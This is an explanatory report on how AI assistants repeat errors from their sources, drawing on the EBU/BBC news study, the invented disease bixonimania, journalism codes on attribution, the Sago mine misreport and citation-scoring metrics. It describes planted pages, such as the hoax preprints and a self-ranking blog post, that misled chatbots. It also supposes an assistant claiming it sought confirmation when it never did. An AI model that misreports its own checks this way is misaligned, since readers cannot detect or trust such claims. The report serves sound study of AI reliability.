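# Responsibility for errors that AI answers take over from their sources

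## What is an inherited error, and how does it differ from an invented one?

An inherited error is a false statement in an AI system's answer that accurately reports the content of its source. For example, in the early summer of 2025, staff at CBC, the Canadian public broadcaster, asked Microsoft's assistant Copilot what NATO does. Copilot answered that the alliance had 30 members and that Sweden was not one of them, although Sweden had joined in 2024 and membership stood at 32. Copilot had accurately cited a 2023 CBC story that was out of date. The case comes from the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a catalogue of faults in AI answers compiled by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public service broadcasters, with the BBC. The toolkit accompanies a larger EBU study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), in which journalists from 18 countries graded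 four assistants on questions about the news.

An invented error, popularly called a hallucination, is a false statement that appears in none of the answer's sources. Google's assistant Gemini made one when the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT asked how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs. Gemini answered that the tariffs on Canada and Mexico applied to certain goods, "including fentanyl-related items". The White House page it cited described the tariffs as punishment for the two countries' failure to act against fentanyl trafficking, and mentioned no tariff on fentanyl goods.

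A reader who opens the White House page will discover Gemini's mistake, but one who opens the CBC story will find the same number Copilot gave. Blame is also harder to assign in the NATO case, because a newsroom published the story and a search system selected it two years later. The audience for such answers is growing. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that 10 per cent of respondents to the Reuters Institute's Digital News Report 2026 use chatbots for news.

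### How a cited answer is made

Assistants that cite web pages generally use some form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches documents and a language model writes an answer from them. The details vary by product, but the process has five steps, and errors can enter at each.

1. Query. The system turns the user's question into one or more searches. A false premise in the question can tilt the results from the start, and so can a narrow instruction. In the BBC/EBU tests each question opened with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which may have helped an old CBC story to the top.
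2. Retrieval. A search index returns pages that match the query. Mistaken, outdated and planted pages come in here, because a page can match a question perfectly and still be wrong.
3. Selection. The system ranks the results and keeps a few, often as short passages cut from longer pages. A publication date at the head of an article, or a disclaimer at its foot, can drop out at this point.
4. Writing. The model composes an answer from the passages and from what it learned in training. Invented errors arise here. So do contradictions: Copilot told the Dutch broadcaster NOS that Pope Francis was the current pope and, in the same answer, gave the date of his death.
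5. Citation. The system attaches links, either while the model writes or afterwards. A link may lead to a page that lacks the claim, or to no page at all. EBU found that 42 per cent of Gemini's responses provided no link to any specific piece of content.

The NATO error entered at retrieval and was not removed at selection. The model then reported the passage correctly and linked to the right article, so improving those last two steps would not have helped the reader. A search agent, a model that chooses its own searches and pages before it answers, goes through the first three steps several times. Each round is another chance to reject a bad page or to pick one up.

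A false claim can also appear in an answer that cites no source. Language models learn from large collections of text but keep no record of where each thing they learned came from. On 29 May 2025, NOS asked Gemini who the pope was. Gemini named Francis, who had died on 21 April. It linked to nothing and suggested that the user search NOS's own website. The error probably came from training text that was true when it was written, since Francis had been pope for twelve years and almost everything written on the subject in that time would have named him.

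That error has a similar history to the one in the NATO case, but nobody can open the source and compare it with the answer. Someone who sees only the answer cannot tell whether the model absorbed the error in training or made it up. Readers can be sure that an error is inherited only if someone can produce the document it came from.

### Faithful and factual

A statement is faithful if it matches its source, whether or not the source is right, and factual if it is true of the world, whatever the source contains. Each property can occur without the other, which gives four combinations. In the table, the two true statements are made up for illustration, and the two false ones are the real answers from Copilot and Gemini.

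| | Factual | False |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | An answer gives NATO 32 members and links to a current membership list with 32 names. | Copilot gives NATO 30 members and links to a 2023 story with that number. This is an inherited error. |
| Unfaithful | An answer gives NATO 32 members and links to the 2023 story, which has 30. | Gemini puts tariffs on "fentanyl-related items" and links to a White House page with no such tariff. This is an invented error. |

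A faithfulness test compares an answer only with the documents it cites. In the simplest version, the tester splits the answer into statements and calculates the fraction that follow from those documents. Copilot's sentence about 30 members follows from the CBC story, so it gets full marks. A sentence that gave the correct number, 32, and linked to the same story would score zero. A developer who trains or selects models on this score alone therefore rewards inherited errors and penalises unacknowledged corrections.

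A little arithmetic shows how the two kinds of error trade places as models improve. Let *f* be the share of statements that are faithful, *p* the share of those faithful statements on which the source is right, and *q* the share of unfaithful statements that happen to be true anyway. Then:

- the rate of inherited errors is *f*(1 − *p*)
- the rate of invented errors is (1 − *f*)(1 − *q*)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that *p* = 0.95 and *q* = 0.2. When *f* is 0.90, inherited errors make up 4.5 per cent of all statements and invented errors 8 per cent. When *f* rises to 0.99, invented errors fall to 0.8 per cent and inherited errors rise to almost 5 per cent. The total error rate falls from 12.5 per cent to under 6 per cent, but most of the remaining errors come from the sources. If *f* reached 1, the system would be right 95 per cent of the time, exactly as often as its sources.

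Faithfulness tests are still useful. They need only two texts and no knowledge of the world, so developers can run them easily and often. Someone who asks for a summary of a document wants it above all to be faithful, even to the document's mistakes. Testing for truth takes much more work. Journalists in the BBC/EBU study reported that a single response could take several hours to check.

Real errors are also harder to sort than the table suggests. In an answer to Radio-Canada, ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau as denouncing a "stupid trade war". His words were "It's a very stupid thing to do", and the EBU lists the answer under altered quotes. But Radio-Canada's evaluator noted that several news outlets had also reported Trudeau as denouncing a "stupid" trade war, and thought ChatGPT's mistake probably came from them. If that is right, an error that looked invented was at least partly inherited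 from sources the answer did not show.

### Kinds of bad source

Age is the simplest way for a source to go bad. The BBC asked Copilot whether to worry about bird flu, and the answer reported a vaccine trial under way in Oxford. The page behind it was a BBC News article from 2006. Nothing was wrong with the article except that nineteen years had passed. (A later section takes up studies of outdated and retracted sources.)

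Errors taken from satire are different, because the writers never offered it as fact. An AI answer can repeat their words accurately and still misrepresent their intent. Perplexity, an AI search service, linked to the Dutch satirical site De Speld in an answer about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and did not mention that the site is satirical. In an answer for Radio France, it relied on a satirical column to explain that arriving in a Tesla at a left-wing family dinner can provoke hostility. On the Musk question, Gemini presented lines from a Radio France comedy segment, including a lewd joke, as reporting. Radio France is a trusted publisher, so a list of reliable outlets would not have prevented that mistake.

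Other pages lack an editor. The toolkit has a category for sources with inadequate editorial control, though it describes placing a site there as a matter of judgement. ChatGPT cited a Reddit thread for a claim about why East Germans vote for the AfD, a German far-right party. Gemini cited opentools.ai, a promotional site that publishes AI-generated news posts, in an answer about hostility to Tesla. Gemini also cited a shared Gemini chat for the statement that the Danish and Greenlandic governments had both declared Greenland not for sale. The statement was correct, but the citation was worthless as evidence because a model's earlier output gives readers no independent reason to believe its later output.

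The toolkit's remaining category is interested parties. When asked how long Vladimir Putin had been president, Gemini relied on two Kremlin pages and one from the Russian embassy in Ireland. The Belgian broadcaster RTBF objected that the answer left out the constitutional changes that had prolonged his rule. A Copilot answer to Radio-Canada comes closer to an inherited error. Copilot said that the United States was imposing tariffs equivalent to those of its trading partners. This was the White House's account, which several economists had refuted. Copilot stated it as fact, though the answer would have been true if it had attributed the claim to the White House.

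Some publishers mean to deceive. The Czech broadcaster ČRo found ChatGPT and Copilot both citing prvnizpravy.cz, a site that the Czech army's secret service had identified as a channel for Russian disinformation. The problem persisted in September 2026, when Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a press freedom organisation, found chatbots supplying material from Russian state outlets under sanctions, according to Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026). Analysts at the Finnish broadcaster Yle considered the weakness general, complaining that assistants put social media posts and personal blogs alongside established news organisations without indicating that their credibility differed.

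### The disease that did not exist

The best-known demonstration of the problem began in 2024, when Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an illness called bixonimania. Its supposed symptoms were sore, itchy eyes and discoloured eyelids, caused by blue light from screens. The name was a clue for doctors, because the ending "-mania" is used for psychiatric conditions, not eye or skin complaints. Osmanovic Thunström wanted a clear case that people could trace through the system to see how a language model takes in information and gives it out again.

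The team published two blog posts on Medium, the first on 16 March 2024. Two papers followed on a preprint server, where researchers post studies before peer review. One, dated 26 April, was about detecting bixonimania with machine learning, and the other, dated 6 May, described a clinical trial with an "r-BS design". Both carried warnings a human reader could hardly miss. At least one contained the sentence "This entire paper is made up." Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* translates the name of the lead author, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, as "lying loser". His university, Asteria Horizon in Nova City, California, does not exist, and neither does the city. The acknowledgements thanked a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of her laboratory aboard the USS Enterprise. Funding supposedly came from the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation,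 for its work in "advanced trickery".

Chris Stokel-Walker reported the story in *Nature* in April 2026, under the headline *Scientists invented a fake disease. AI told people it was real*. According to Smithsonian magazine's summary of his report, Copilot was describing bixonimania in April 2024 as "indeed an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Gemini said that excessive exposure to blue light caused it, and ChatGPT advised users on whether their symptoms might mean that they had it. Some users had asked about bixonimania by name, which invites an answer that assumes the disease exists. Others had asked only about discoloured eyelids and blue light, and the chatbot supplied the diagnosis. The second case is more worrying because those users had no reason to suspect a hoax or check for one.

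Osmanovic Thunström presents the experiment as a lesson about training data, and says she had not expected preprints, which she calls academia's tabloids, to carry so much weight. But the earliest answers probably drew on live web search, because they appeared in April 2024, only weeks after the first blog post, and developers seldom retrain a model that fast. Over time, both training data and web search may have contributed.

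Whether these were inherited errors in the strict sense depends on how much of the source one counts. The chatbots' statements matched the papers' claims about the disease but left out the papers' disclosure that they were fabricated. A system that works from short passages could report each one accurately, never reach the disclosure, and so misrepresent the paper as a whole, as can also happen with satire.

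People made the same mistake. In November 2024 the medical journal *Cureus* published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with periorbital melanosis (POM), or dark skin around the eyes. The study found an association between screen time and the severity of the condition. In discussing this result, it said that "Bixonimania is an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" and that research on the mechanism was under way, and cited one of the preprints. Only the reference number shows that the claim came from someone else. *Cureus* retracted the paper on 30 March 2026.

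For those sixteen months, a search for bixonimania could turn up the peer-reviewed *Cureus* article as well as the preprints. The article contained no evidence of its own for the disease, and its claim traced back to the hoax. Sources are independent only if they did not get a claim from one another or from a common origin. A system that only counts agreeing pages would have treated the article as confirmation.

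In 2025, ChatGPT could still suggest bixonimania to a user with matching symptoms. The preprint server has since taken both papers down, and several AI systems began to give corrected answers after the *Nature* report. The corrections are weak evidence that these systems had become better at judging sources, because prominent articles about the hoax were online by then, and a system that repeats whatever it finds would repeat those too.

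### What the BBC/EBU study counted

Bixonimania shows that inherited errors happen, but a single planted disease cannot show how common they are. The largest body of evidence on errors in AI news answers is the BBC/EBU study. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 public service media organisations working in 14 languages put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real audience searches and were not chosen to cause errors. In all, 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers to these questions for accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, editorialising and context. An issue was "significant" if it could materially mislead a reader. The journalists judged each answer by the facts as they stood on the day the assistant produced it.

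Forty-five per cent of the answers had at least one significant issue, and 81 per cent had an issue of some size. Sourcing was the most frequent trouble, with significant issues in 31 per cent of answers, ahead of accuracy at 20 per cent and context at 14. Gemini did worst by a wide margin:

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
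| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

These figures describe products that have since changed a great deal. ChatGPT was then running GPT-4o, and Gemini was running 2.5 Flash. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with a significant issue had already fallen from 51 per cent in the first round, in December 2024, to 37 per cent in this one.

The assistants declined only 17 of 3,113 questions, about half of one per cent. The EBU also cites a finding by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, that chatbots failed to respond to 31 per cent of its test questions in August 2024 and to none a year later, after they had adopted live web search. A system that can always find a page to repeat is more prone to inherited errors.

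The study does not count inherited errors separately. Its definition of accuracy covers both whether a claim is true and whether it matches the cited source. The study notes only that some factual errors came from misreading up-to-date sources, while at other times "sources themselves were out of date". It gives the NATO answer as an example.

The raw counts do not show how many errors were inherited. Evaluators who found a significant factual inaccuracy also said whether the assistant had inaccurately reproduced their own organisation's content. The four assistants together gave 464 answers with significant factual inaccuracies, and evaluators answered yes for 288 of them. So in at least 62 per cent of the inaccurate answers, the assistant had garbled a source. The other 176 cannot be used as an estimate of inherited errors, because they also include fabrications and distortions of other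 publishers' pages.

A better estimate would start from the number of answers that evaluators marked as inaccurate but supported by their cited sources. The published tables give separate totals for accuracy and sourcing, but not this number. Even this number would leave out some inherited errors, because an evaluator might reasonably mark an answer down on sourcing for citing an outdated or satirical page.

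Other tests measure related problems. The BBC's first study, published in February 2025, found that almost a fifth of the AI answers citing BBC content introduced factual errors that were not in that content, as DW reports. A test published in August 2026 by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard came much closer to measuring inherited errors. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that they put 30 questions based on false narratives from Russia, China and Iran to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra monastery, although Russia had shelled it. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods, while the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

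That result is encouraging for how chatbots handle well-known propaganda, but it doesn't show how often they inherit errors, because the test measures whether an answer challenges a falsehood already in the question. A chatbot could fail by agreeing with the user, without drawing on any inaccurate source. It could also pass every question and still repeat an old news story's figure of 30 NATO members, since such a story isn't propaganda and fact-checkers have no reason to debunk it.

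## What do journalists owe readers when they repeat someone else's claim?

News organisations dealt with inherited errors long before AI systems existed. A newspaper can quote a mayor's death toll accurately and still mislead its readers if the mayor is wrong. Most large newsrooms therefore have written rules on secondhand claims. The best known in the United States is the code of the Society of Professional Journalists (SPJ), a voluntary guide that nobody enforces. The BBC has its own standards, as do Reuters and the Associated Press (AP), which supply news to other outlets.

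Two of these codes have changed recently. SPJ members approved a new version in early October 2026, with 93 per cent in favour, according to SPJ Colorado Pro Chapter's *SPJ revises its Code of Ethics as journalism faces new challenges* (2026). It is the first revision in twelve years and covers subjects including machine-generated content, verification and openness about sources. The BBC's current Editorial Guidelines replaced the 2019 edition on 1 September 2025, according to Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines*.

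### Rules for secondhand claims

Reporters are supposed to get as close as they can to the origin of a claim. The Society of Professional Journalists' 2014 text, which appears in its *Code* (2024), told them to verify information before releasing it and to use original sources whenever possible. According to Reuters' *Standards & Values*, the best source on an event is generally a Reuters journalist or camera that witnessed it. Reuters also notes that if a French politician gives an interview to an American newspaper and a reporter translates the printed quotes back into French, the result will almost certainly differ from the politician's words. In such cases, Reuters advises its staff to use fewer direct quotes and more reported speech.

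When journalists cannot check a source, they usually look for a second one. Reuters prefers two or more, and will run a story from a single anonymous source only in exceptional cases and after special authorisation. The BBC's *Breaking News*, an older set of desk rules for the BBC News website, set a general aim of two independent sources, with exceptions. The desk could sometimes run a story on the word of the Press Association, a British news agency, but had to treat a specific death toll from the same agency with caution until BBC staff had confirmed it. It could also rely on an AP report from Washington about a Pentagon statement. These exceptions depend on what each source was in a position to know, so the desk could accept an agency's word on one detail of a story and still need confirmation of another.

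The codes also require reporters to name their sources, so that readers can judge those sources. Reuters wants a handout video to be labeled with the supplier's name, such as Greenpeace or the US Army, and not just "handout". When the Associated Press agrees to keep a source anonymous, its reporters should describe the person's position as specifically as possible and, where it matters, the motive for talking, according to its *When is it OK to use anonymous sources*.

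Anonymous claims in other outlets' stories are a harder case, because the reporter who repeats one doesn't know who made it. The Associated Press' *AP News Values and Principles* (2024) calls for "the most careful scrutiny" of such reports and applies AP's own rules on anonymous sources to them. AP must therefore make its own judgement even when a rival has already published the claim. While drafting the 2014 SPJ code, the society's ethics committee explained in notes for its *Ethics Code Revision Project* that reporters should also verify what other news outlets report, because unverified repetition was growing.

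Sometimes a reporter can neither confirm a claim nor ignore it. Reuters tells staff to be explicit about what they don't know and generally to report facts, not rumours. It makes an exception when a rumour is moving a financial market, because readers need to know why prices are changing. Even then, the reporter should try to verify or disprove the rumour. When a claim accuses someone of wrongdoing, Reuters treats the chance to reply as a duty of fairness, and SPJ, in its 2014 text, told journalists to seek a response diligently.

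### Does attribution shift the responsibility?

Attribution tells readers whose claim a statement is, but it does not release the journalist from responsibility for the claim. This holds even though "police say 7,000 people marched" remains true if the police miscounted. Reuters states the principle most plainly. Its named sources "are responsible for the information they provide", but the agency remains liable for accuracy, balance and legal dangers. With unnamed sources, Reuters accepts sole responsibility.

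The SPJ code does not settle the question so directly. Its 2014 text made journalists responsible for the accuracy of their work and listed identifying sources as a separate duty, without suggesting that one could replace the other. The French news agency AFP (2018) comes close to distinguishing faithful statements from factual ones. It notes that a reporter can accurately quote a politician who has the facts wrong, and it tells journalists to ask an aid worker who gives a casualty figure where they learned it.

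AP's position is similar in principle, since it applies its own tests to what others report. But it also uses attribution to show the limits of its knowledge. An AP memo described in *Associated Press to increase attribution to other news sites and sources* told staff to credit the source of any information that AP had neither gathered nor confirmed. If that information proved wrong, the correction had to name the source, which tells readers where the mistake began. AP still has to correct the mistake itself.

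The BBC's desk rules went furthest in using attribution to limit what the BBC itself claimed. Agencies often supplied crowd sizes for rallies, and readers sometimes challenged the figures. The BBC told its website staff that these figures were very difficult to stand by because nobody from the BBC had been there to count. It told them to attribute the numbers to the police or the organisers, preferably both. Its example was a London rally that the Stop the War Coalition put at 15,000 people and the police at about 7,000.

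This is a good use of attribution, because giving both figures shows readers that the number is disputed and that both parties have an interest in it. The BBC takes responsibility only for the smaller claim that each party gave its figure. It is still responsible for choosing to publish the figures and for leaving out anything it knew against them. If a BBC reporter had counted 3,000 people, the same sentence would be accurate but misleading.

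Practice can be looser than the codes. The Baron's *Top editor denies Reuters has abandoned accuracy for speed* (2009) reports that in October 2009 a senior Reuters editor defended the agency against complaints that it had put speed before accuracy. He described a policy of picking up significant stories from "normally reliable media that are in a position to know", acknowledging the source carefully and checking the story quickly. He said Reuters journalists turned down local media stories hundreds of times a day because they seemed wrong or trivial. This filters out some claims, but the policy still means that others reach readers before Reuters has confirmed them, with the attribution as a temporary warning.

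The danger is greatest with news of a death. An opinion piece in The Hill gave two examples of the haste that SPJ's 2014 code was meant to stop. News outlets reported the deaths of Gabrielle Giffords, a member of Congress who had been shot, in January 2011 and Joe Paterno, a football coach, in January 2012. Both were alive at the time. A hospital or family can usually confirm or deny a death within hours, so an outlet that waits loses little except the chance to report it first.

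### The Sago mine

The Sago mine disaster is a harder test of these rules, because the reporters' sources were named and seemed well placed to know. On 2 January 2006 an explosion trapped thirteen coal miners underground in West Virginia. Rescuers found one body the next evening. Shortly before midnight they reached the other twelve men and found only one, Randal McCloy, alive.

The rescuers were wearing breathing apparatus and had to send their message to the surface through a chain of radio relays. The message changed along the way, and people in the command centre heard that all twelve were alive. The news reached the families waiting in a nearby church, who began to celebrate. Relatives told reporters outside. Joe Manchin, the state's governor, was with the families and appeared to confirm the news when he spoke of miracles.

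AP published the story within minutes and attributed it to family members. CNN and other channels carried it live. Several large newspapers, including *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *USA Today*, were finishing their late editions and reported on their front pages that twelve miners had survived. The false report stood for roughly three hours. The mining company soon had reason to doubt the first message but did not tell the families until about three in the morning.

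Reporters had many relatives and a governor as sources for the story, but all of them were relying on the same garbled message. None had seen the miners or spoken to anyone who had. A reporter could have discovered this by asking a relative or the governor, "How do you know?" Reporters could also have asked the company for confirmation, or asked the local hospital how many survivors it was expecting.

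Not every newsroom had time for all of this. A newspaper with a midnight deadline had minutes, while a television channel had three hours, during which the lack of an official announcement became stranger. But even an editor with one minute left could have changed the headline to attribute the report of the rescue to the families and added that the company had not confirmed it. The addition matters more than the attribution because "Families say 12 miners are alive" would have been accurate, but most readers would reasonably have assumed that the families had been officially told.

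*The Inter-Mountain*, a small newspaper in nearby Elkins, avoided the mistake. Its reporter stayed where officials held their briefings, and no official came to announce a rescue. The paper was also lucky that it came out in the afternoon, which gave it hours to spare.

Journalists disagreed afterwards about how much blame they deserved. AP's managing editor defended the agency, saying it had accurately reported what credible sources, the families and the governor, had told it. Greg Mitchell, who edited the trade magazine *Editor & Publisher*, was scathing about the coverage. AP did report its sources faithfully, but by the standard Reuters sets for itself, an agency remains liable for accuracy even when it names its source. The reports also left out the most useful fact available that night, that nobody in charge of the rescue had confirmed the claim.

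### Rumours on news websites

Journalists can repeat claims without checking them as a matter of routine, not only in emergencies like Sago. Craig Silverman, a journalist who specialises in verification, studied this practice for Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism in *Lies, Damn Lies, and Viral Content* (2015). Between August and December 2014, he and a research assistant followed more than 100 online rumours through about 1,500 news articles. They recorded how each outlet presented a rumour and whether its coverage changed as evidence came in.

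Silverman found that many sites did little or no checking of their own. They linked to another outlet's story, which often linked to a third, and a reader who followed the links might never reach anyone with direct knowledge. Writers protected themselves with hedges such as "reportedly" or "allegedly", which show that the outlet has some doubt but not how much or why. Headlines often left out the hedges, so a claim treated as unconfirmed in the text could appear as fact in the headline, which is all that many people see.

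Outlets that had spread a rumour often failed to return to it once somebody had established whether it was true, so their original stories stayed online unchanged. Silverman chose widely circulating rumours, so his findings don't give an error rate for news in general. They do show how a search in 2014 could have returned a page of articles that agreed with each other and seemed carefully worded, but had no reporting behind them.

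There is a case for covering rumours before anyone has confirmed or disproved them. In CJR's *Revising the Ethics Code* (2026), Tom Rosenstiel, an outside adviser on the latest revision of SPJ's code, says that the press once saw itself as controlling what people know, but now works more as an annotator of what they have already heard from others. If readers already know a rumour, silence won't protect them from it. But an annotator has to add information, such as where the rumour came from or what evidence is missing, and the word "reportedly" adds almost none.

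### How far the comparison with AI holds

An AI assistant that writes an answer from web pages does something similar to what these sites did. It rewords another publisher's claim and often states it as fact, with at most a link beside it. The comparison is strongest when a user asks a question about the world and lets the assistant choose the sources. It is weaker when a user asks for a summary of one document, because the assistant then works more like a translator.

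For such questions, the rule about original sources is easy to apply to AI systems. Copilot could have avoided its outdated answer about NATO by checking the alliance's own list of members. The medical article that mentioned bixonimania cited one of the hoax preprints, and a system that read the whole preprint would have found the admission that it was made up. Following a chain of citations is tedious for a reporter on deadline, but software can do it in seconds and in many languages, so a developer has less excuse than a busy newsroom for not checking the original source.

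Naming the source and admitting what is unconfirmed are also within a model's power, since both need only a few more words. The difficulty is knowing when to add them. A model that put "according to" in front of every sentence would be as unhelpful as a website that wrote "reportedly" in every story. (The next section looks at how readers respond to attributed claims.)

Looking for a second source is more complicated for a model, because many articles can repeat the same error. A model can read fifty articles in the time a reporter needs to dial a number, but at one in the morning on 4 January 2006, fifty articles about the Sago mine disaster would all have wrongly reported twelve survivors. Reading more of them would have made a model more confident without giving it new information. It would have been better to check whether each article named someone who had seen the miners. No article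 could have done so, and a careful model could have noticed that gap from the text alone. It could then have answered that relatives were reporting a rescue and that no article quoted a rescuer or the company.

It could not have closed the gap, though. A reporter can create new evidence by asking the governor how he knows, while a model that answers from published pages can only find evidence that someone else has already gathered. Giving it an email account or a telephone would help only if the user were willing to wait, because people do not reply within the few seconds an answer normally takes. Reuters tells its journalists that "It's better to be late than wrong", but an assistant usually cannot delay its answer. The closest it can come is to abstain (decline to answer because the evidence does not settle the question) or to state clearly which part is unconfirmed.

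The same limit affects the right of reply. A model that repeats an accusation should search for a published denial and include it. That works for a minister or a large company, whose press office will have issued a statement. A private person may not have published anything, or may not even know about the accusation. Newspapers have to contact that person before publication, and the person can at least read the article afterwards. An assistant's answer appears on one user's screen, where the accused will probably never see it. For serious accusations against private people, the lack of an online denial should therefore count for very little, and a model has good reason to require stronger evidence before repeating the claim.

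Newsrooms also have editors. The BBC told website staff to ask someone more senior when they were unsure about a source. But editors can't review every AI answer. If an assistant gave a million answers a day and each took one minute to approve, the work would require more than 2,000 editors on eight-hour shifts. One minute is also far too short, since some answers in the EBU study took journalists several hours to check. A developer can use a second model as a checker, but if it reads the same pages it may accept the same mistake. People therefore have to exercise judgement earlier, by setting rules about which kinds of claim need more evidence, with deaths, crimes and medical advice as obvious candidates. Reuters has a similar rule for sources, requiring special permission for a story with one anonymous source.

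The codes also assume that a person will answer for the result. SPJ's draft of August 2026 held journalists "ethically responsible for their work, regardless of the tools and technology used". Nicholas Diakopoulos, who advised the committee on AI, told CJR that some journalists might be comfortable letting a model write an article from material they had gathered, but would have to be responsible for it. A reporter who publishes a chatbot's mistake is therefore responsible for it, but when a reader asks the chatbot directly, no journalist is involved. The people closest to an editor's role are then those at the company who chose the search index, set the rules for evidence and decided how quickly the system must answer. Their decisions affect millions of answers, so a weak rule can do far more damage than one careless reporter, and improving it can prevent the same mistake across those answers.

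## What changes when an answer names its source?

An AI company has to decide how its assistant should present a claim that the assistant found on a web page but did not confirm. The assistant can name the source in the sentence, put a link beside the claim, do both, or do neither. The choice changes what the assistant asserts and how much work a reader must do to find a mistake.

### Four ways to word one claim

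Bob Marley's home in Kingston became a museum on 11 May 1986, the fifth anniversary of his death, and Jamaica's *Daily Gleaner* reported the opening the next day. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, gave the year as 1987. *The New York Times* described the mistake in April 2026, in an article that the Miami Herald also ran as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*. Google had linked to three pages: a Facebook page belonging to Marley's daughter Cedella that didn't give an opening date, a travel blog with inexact information, and a Wikipedia page that gave both 1986 and 1987.

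Suppose an assistant has read only the Wikipedia page and has settled on 1987. It could word the claim in four ways:

| Wording | What the assistant asserts | What the reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| "The museum opened in 1987." | The museum opened in 1987. | Nothing, without starting a new search. |
| "The museum opened in 1987", with a link to Wikipedia | The museum opened in 1987 and, by implication, the linked page supports this. | Whether the page gives that year. |
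| "According to Wikipedia, the museum opened in 1987." | Wikipedia gives 1987. | Whether it does. The reader also knows whose claim it is without opening anything. |
| "According to Wikipedia, the museum opened in 1987, but we could not confirm this." | Wikipedia gives 1987, and the assistant looked for confirmation and found none. | Whether Wikipedia gives 1987, but not whether the assistant really looked. |

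Adding a link does not weaken an assertion. The museum did not open in 1987, so a sentence saying it did is false with or without a link. Adding "according to Wikipedia" makes the sentence true but still misleading, because the same Wikipedia page also gives 1986. An assistant that noticed both dates should report both, as the BBC told its website staff to do with disputed crowd figures.

An assistant that writes "We could not confirm this" also makes a claim about its own work. If it never ran a second search, it has invented an error that no reader can detect. A more specific wording would be safer and more useful, such as "Wikipedia gives both 1986 and 1987, and I found no newspaper report of the opening." The reader then knows what is missing and where to look for it.

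Naming the source helps most when the name gives the reader a reason to doubt the claim. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, tested Google with a blog post that ranked tech journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a championship he had made up. A day later, Google also ranked him first. If Google had written "According to Thomas Germain, the best hot-dog eater in tech journalism is Thomas Germain", readers would have needed no further warning. "According to Wikipedia" helps much less, because most readers already know that Wikipedia is usually right and sometimes wrong, and they can't tell from the name whether a particular date is correct.

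Naming the source matters even more for opinions than for facts. When the Czech broadcaster ČRo asked Copilot what NATO does, its answer included the claim that membership provides "the best security guarantees in modern history". According to EBU's toolkit, the claim came from an interview with the politician Alexandr Vondra. The answer gave only a link, so the claim looked like an established fact. A reader would have recognised it as a politician's opinion if the answer had named Vondra.

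### What citation tests measure

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) turns the phrase "according to" into a formal test. A statement, *s*, is "attributable to identified sources" (AIS) if the system supplies a set of passages, *P*, along with it, and an ordinary reader would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*". The reader interprets *s* as of the time the system made the statement.

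In the paper's main example, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system answers "he was 25 years old". The annotator first expands this into the standalone sentence "George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* came out". The annotator then compares it with a passage that gives Harrison's birth date as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968. The statement passes because a reader can work out his age from the two dates, even though the passage does not state it.

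The reference to time gives some protection against old pages. Copilot's answer in 2025 that NATO had 30 members was a claim about 2025, and strictly speaking a story from 2023 cannot support it. An annotator who noticed the date could reject the answer. But an answer based on a page that was wrong when it was published would still pass. Rashkin and colleagues say openly that they avoid judging whether statements are true and leave the quality of the source to other measures.

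Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, used the AIS test to score whole answers. They defined two quantities:

- citation recall = (statements that their citations fully support) ÷ (all statements about the outside world)
- citation precision = (*a* + *b*) ÷ *N*

*N* is the number of citations in the answer, and *a* is the number that support the whole of their statement. *b* is the number of citations that each support part of a statement, provided that together they support all of it and none does so alone. Unsupported statements lower an answer's recall, and irrelevant links lower its precision.

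Here is a made-up answer about the Marley museum with three statements and four linked pages:

| Statement | True? | Linked pages | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The museum opened in 1987. | No | A, a blog that gives 1987 | Yes, by A |
| It is in Kingston, in Marley's former home. | Yes | B, which mentions only the city, and C, which mentions only the house | Yes, by B and C together |
| Marley died in 1981. | Yes | D, a list of opening hours | No |

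Two of the three statements have full support, so recall is 67 per cent. Three of the four pages, all but D, count towards precision, so precision is 75 per cent. Liu and colleagues combine the two in a score called *F*₁, which is twice the product of recall and precision divided by their sum, or 0.71 here.

The only false statement passes, and a true one fails. If the assistant had found the *Gleaner*'s report, linked to it and written 1986, all three scores would have been the same, because neither formula contains a term for whether the source is right. Liu and colleagues themselves write that "verifiability is not *factuality*".

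Liu and colleagues' results also suggest that a system can score well by closely copying its sources, which means copying their mistakes too. Bing Chat stayed closest to the wording of the pages it cited and had the highest precision, at 89.5 per cent. The study compared only four systems, so this pattern is only suggestive.

A good score doesn't prove that the claim came from the linked page. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, point out that a model may answer "Paris" both with and without a passage that names Paris, so an answer that matches the passage may still come from what the model learned in training. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) notes in its review of earlier audits that assistants also read some pages they never link to. A link shows a reader where to find support for a claim, but tracing an error to its origin and fixing it there requires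 a record of what the assistant used.

### How well the links hold up

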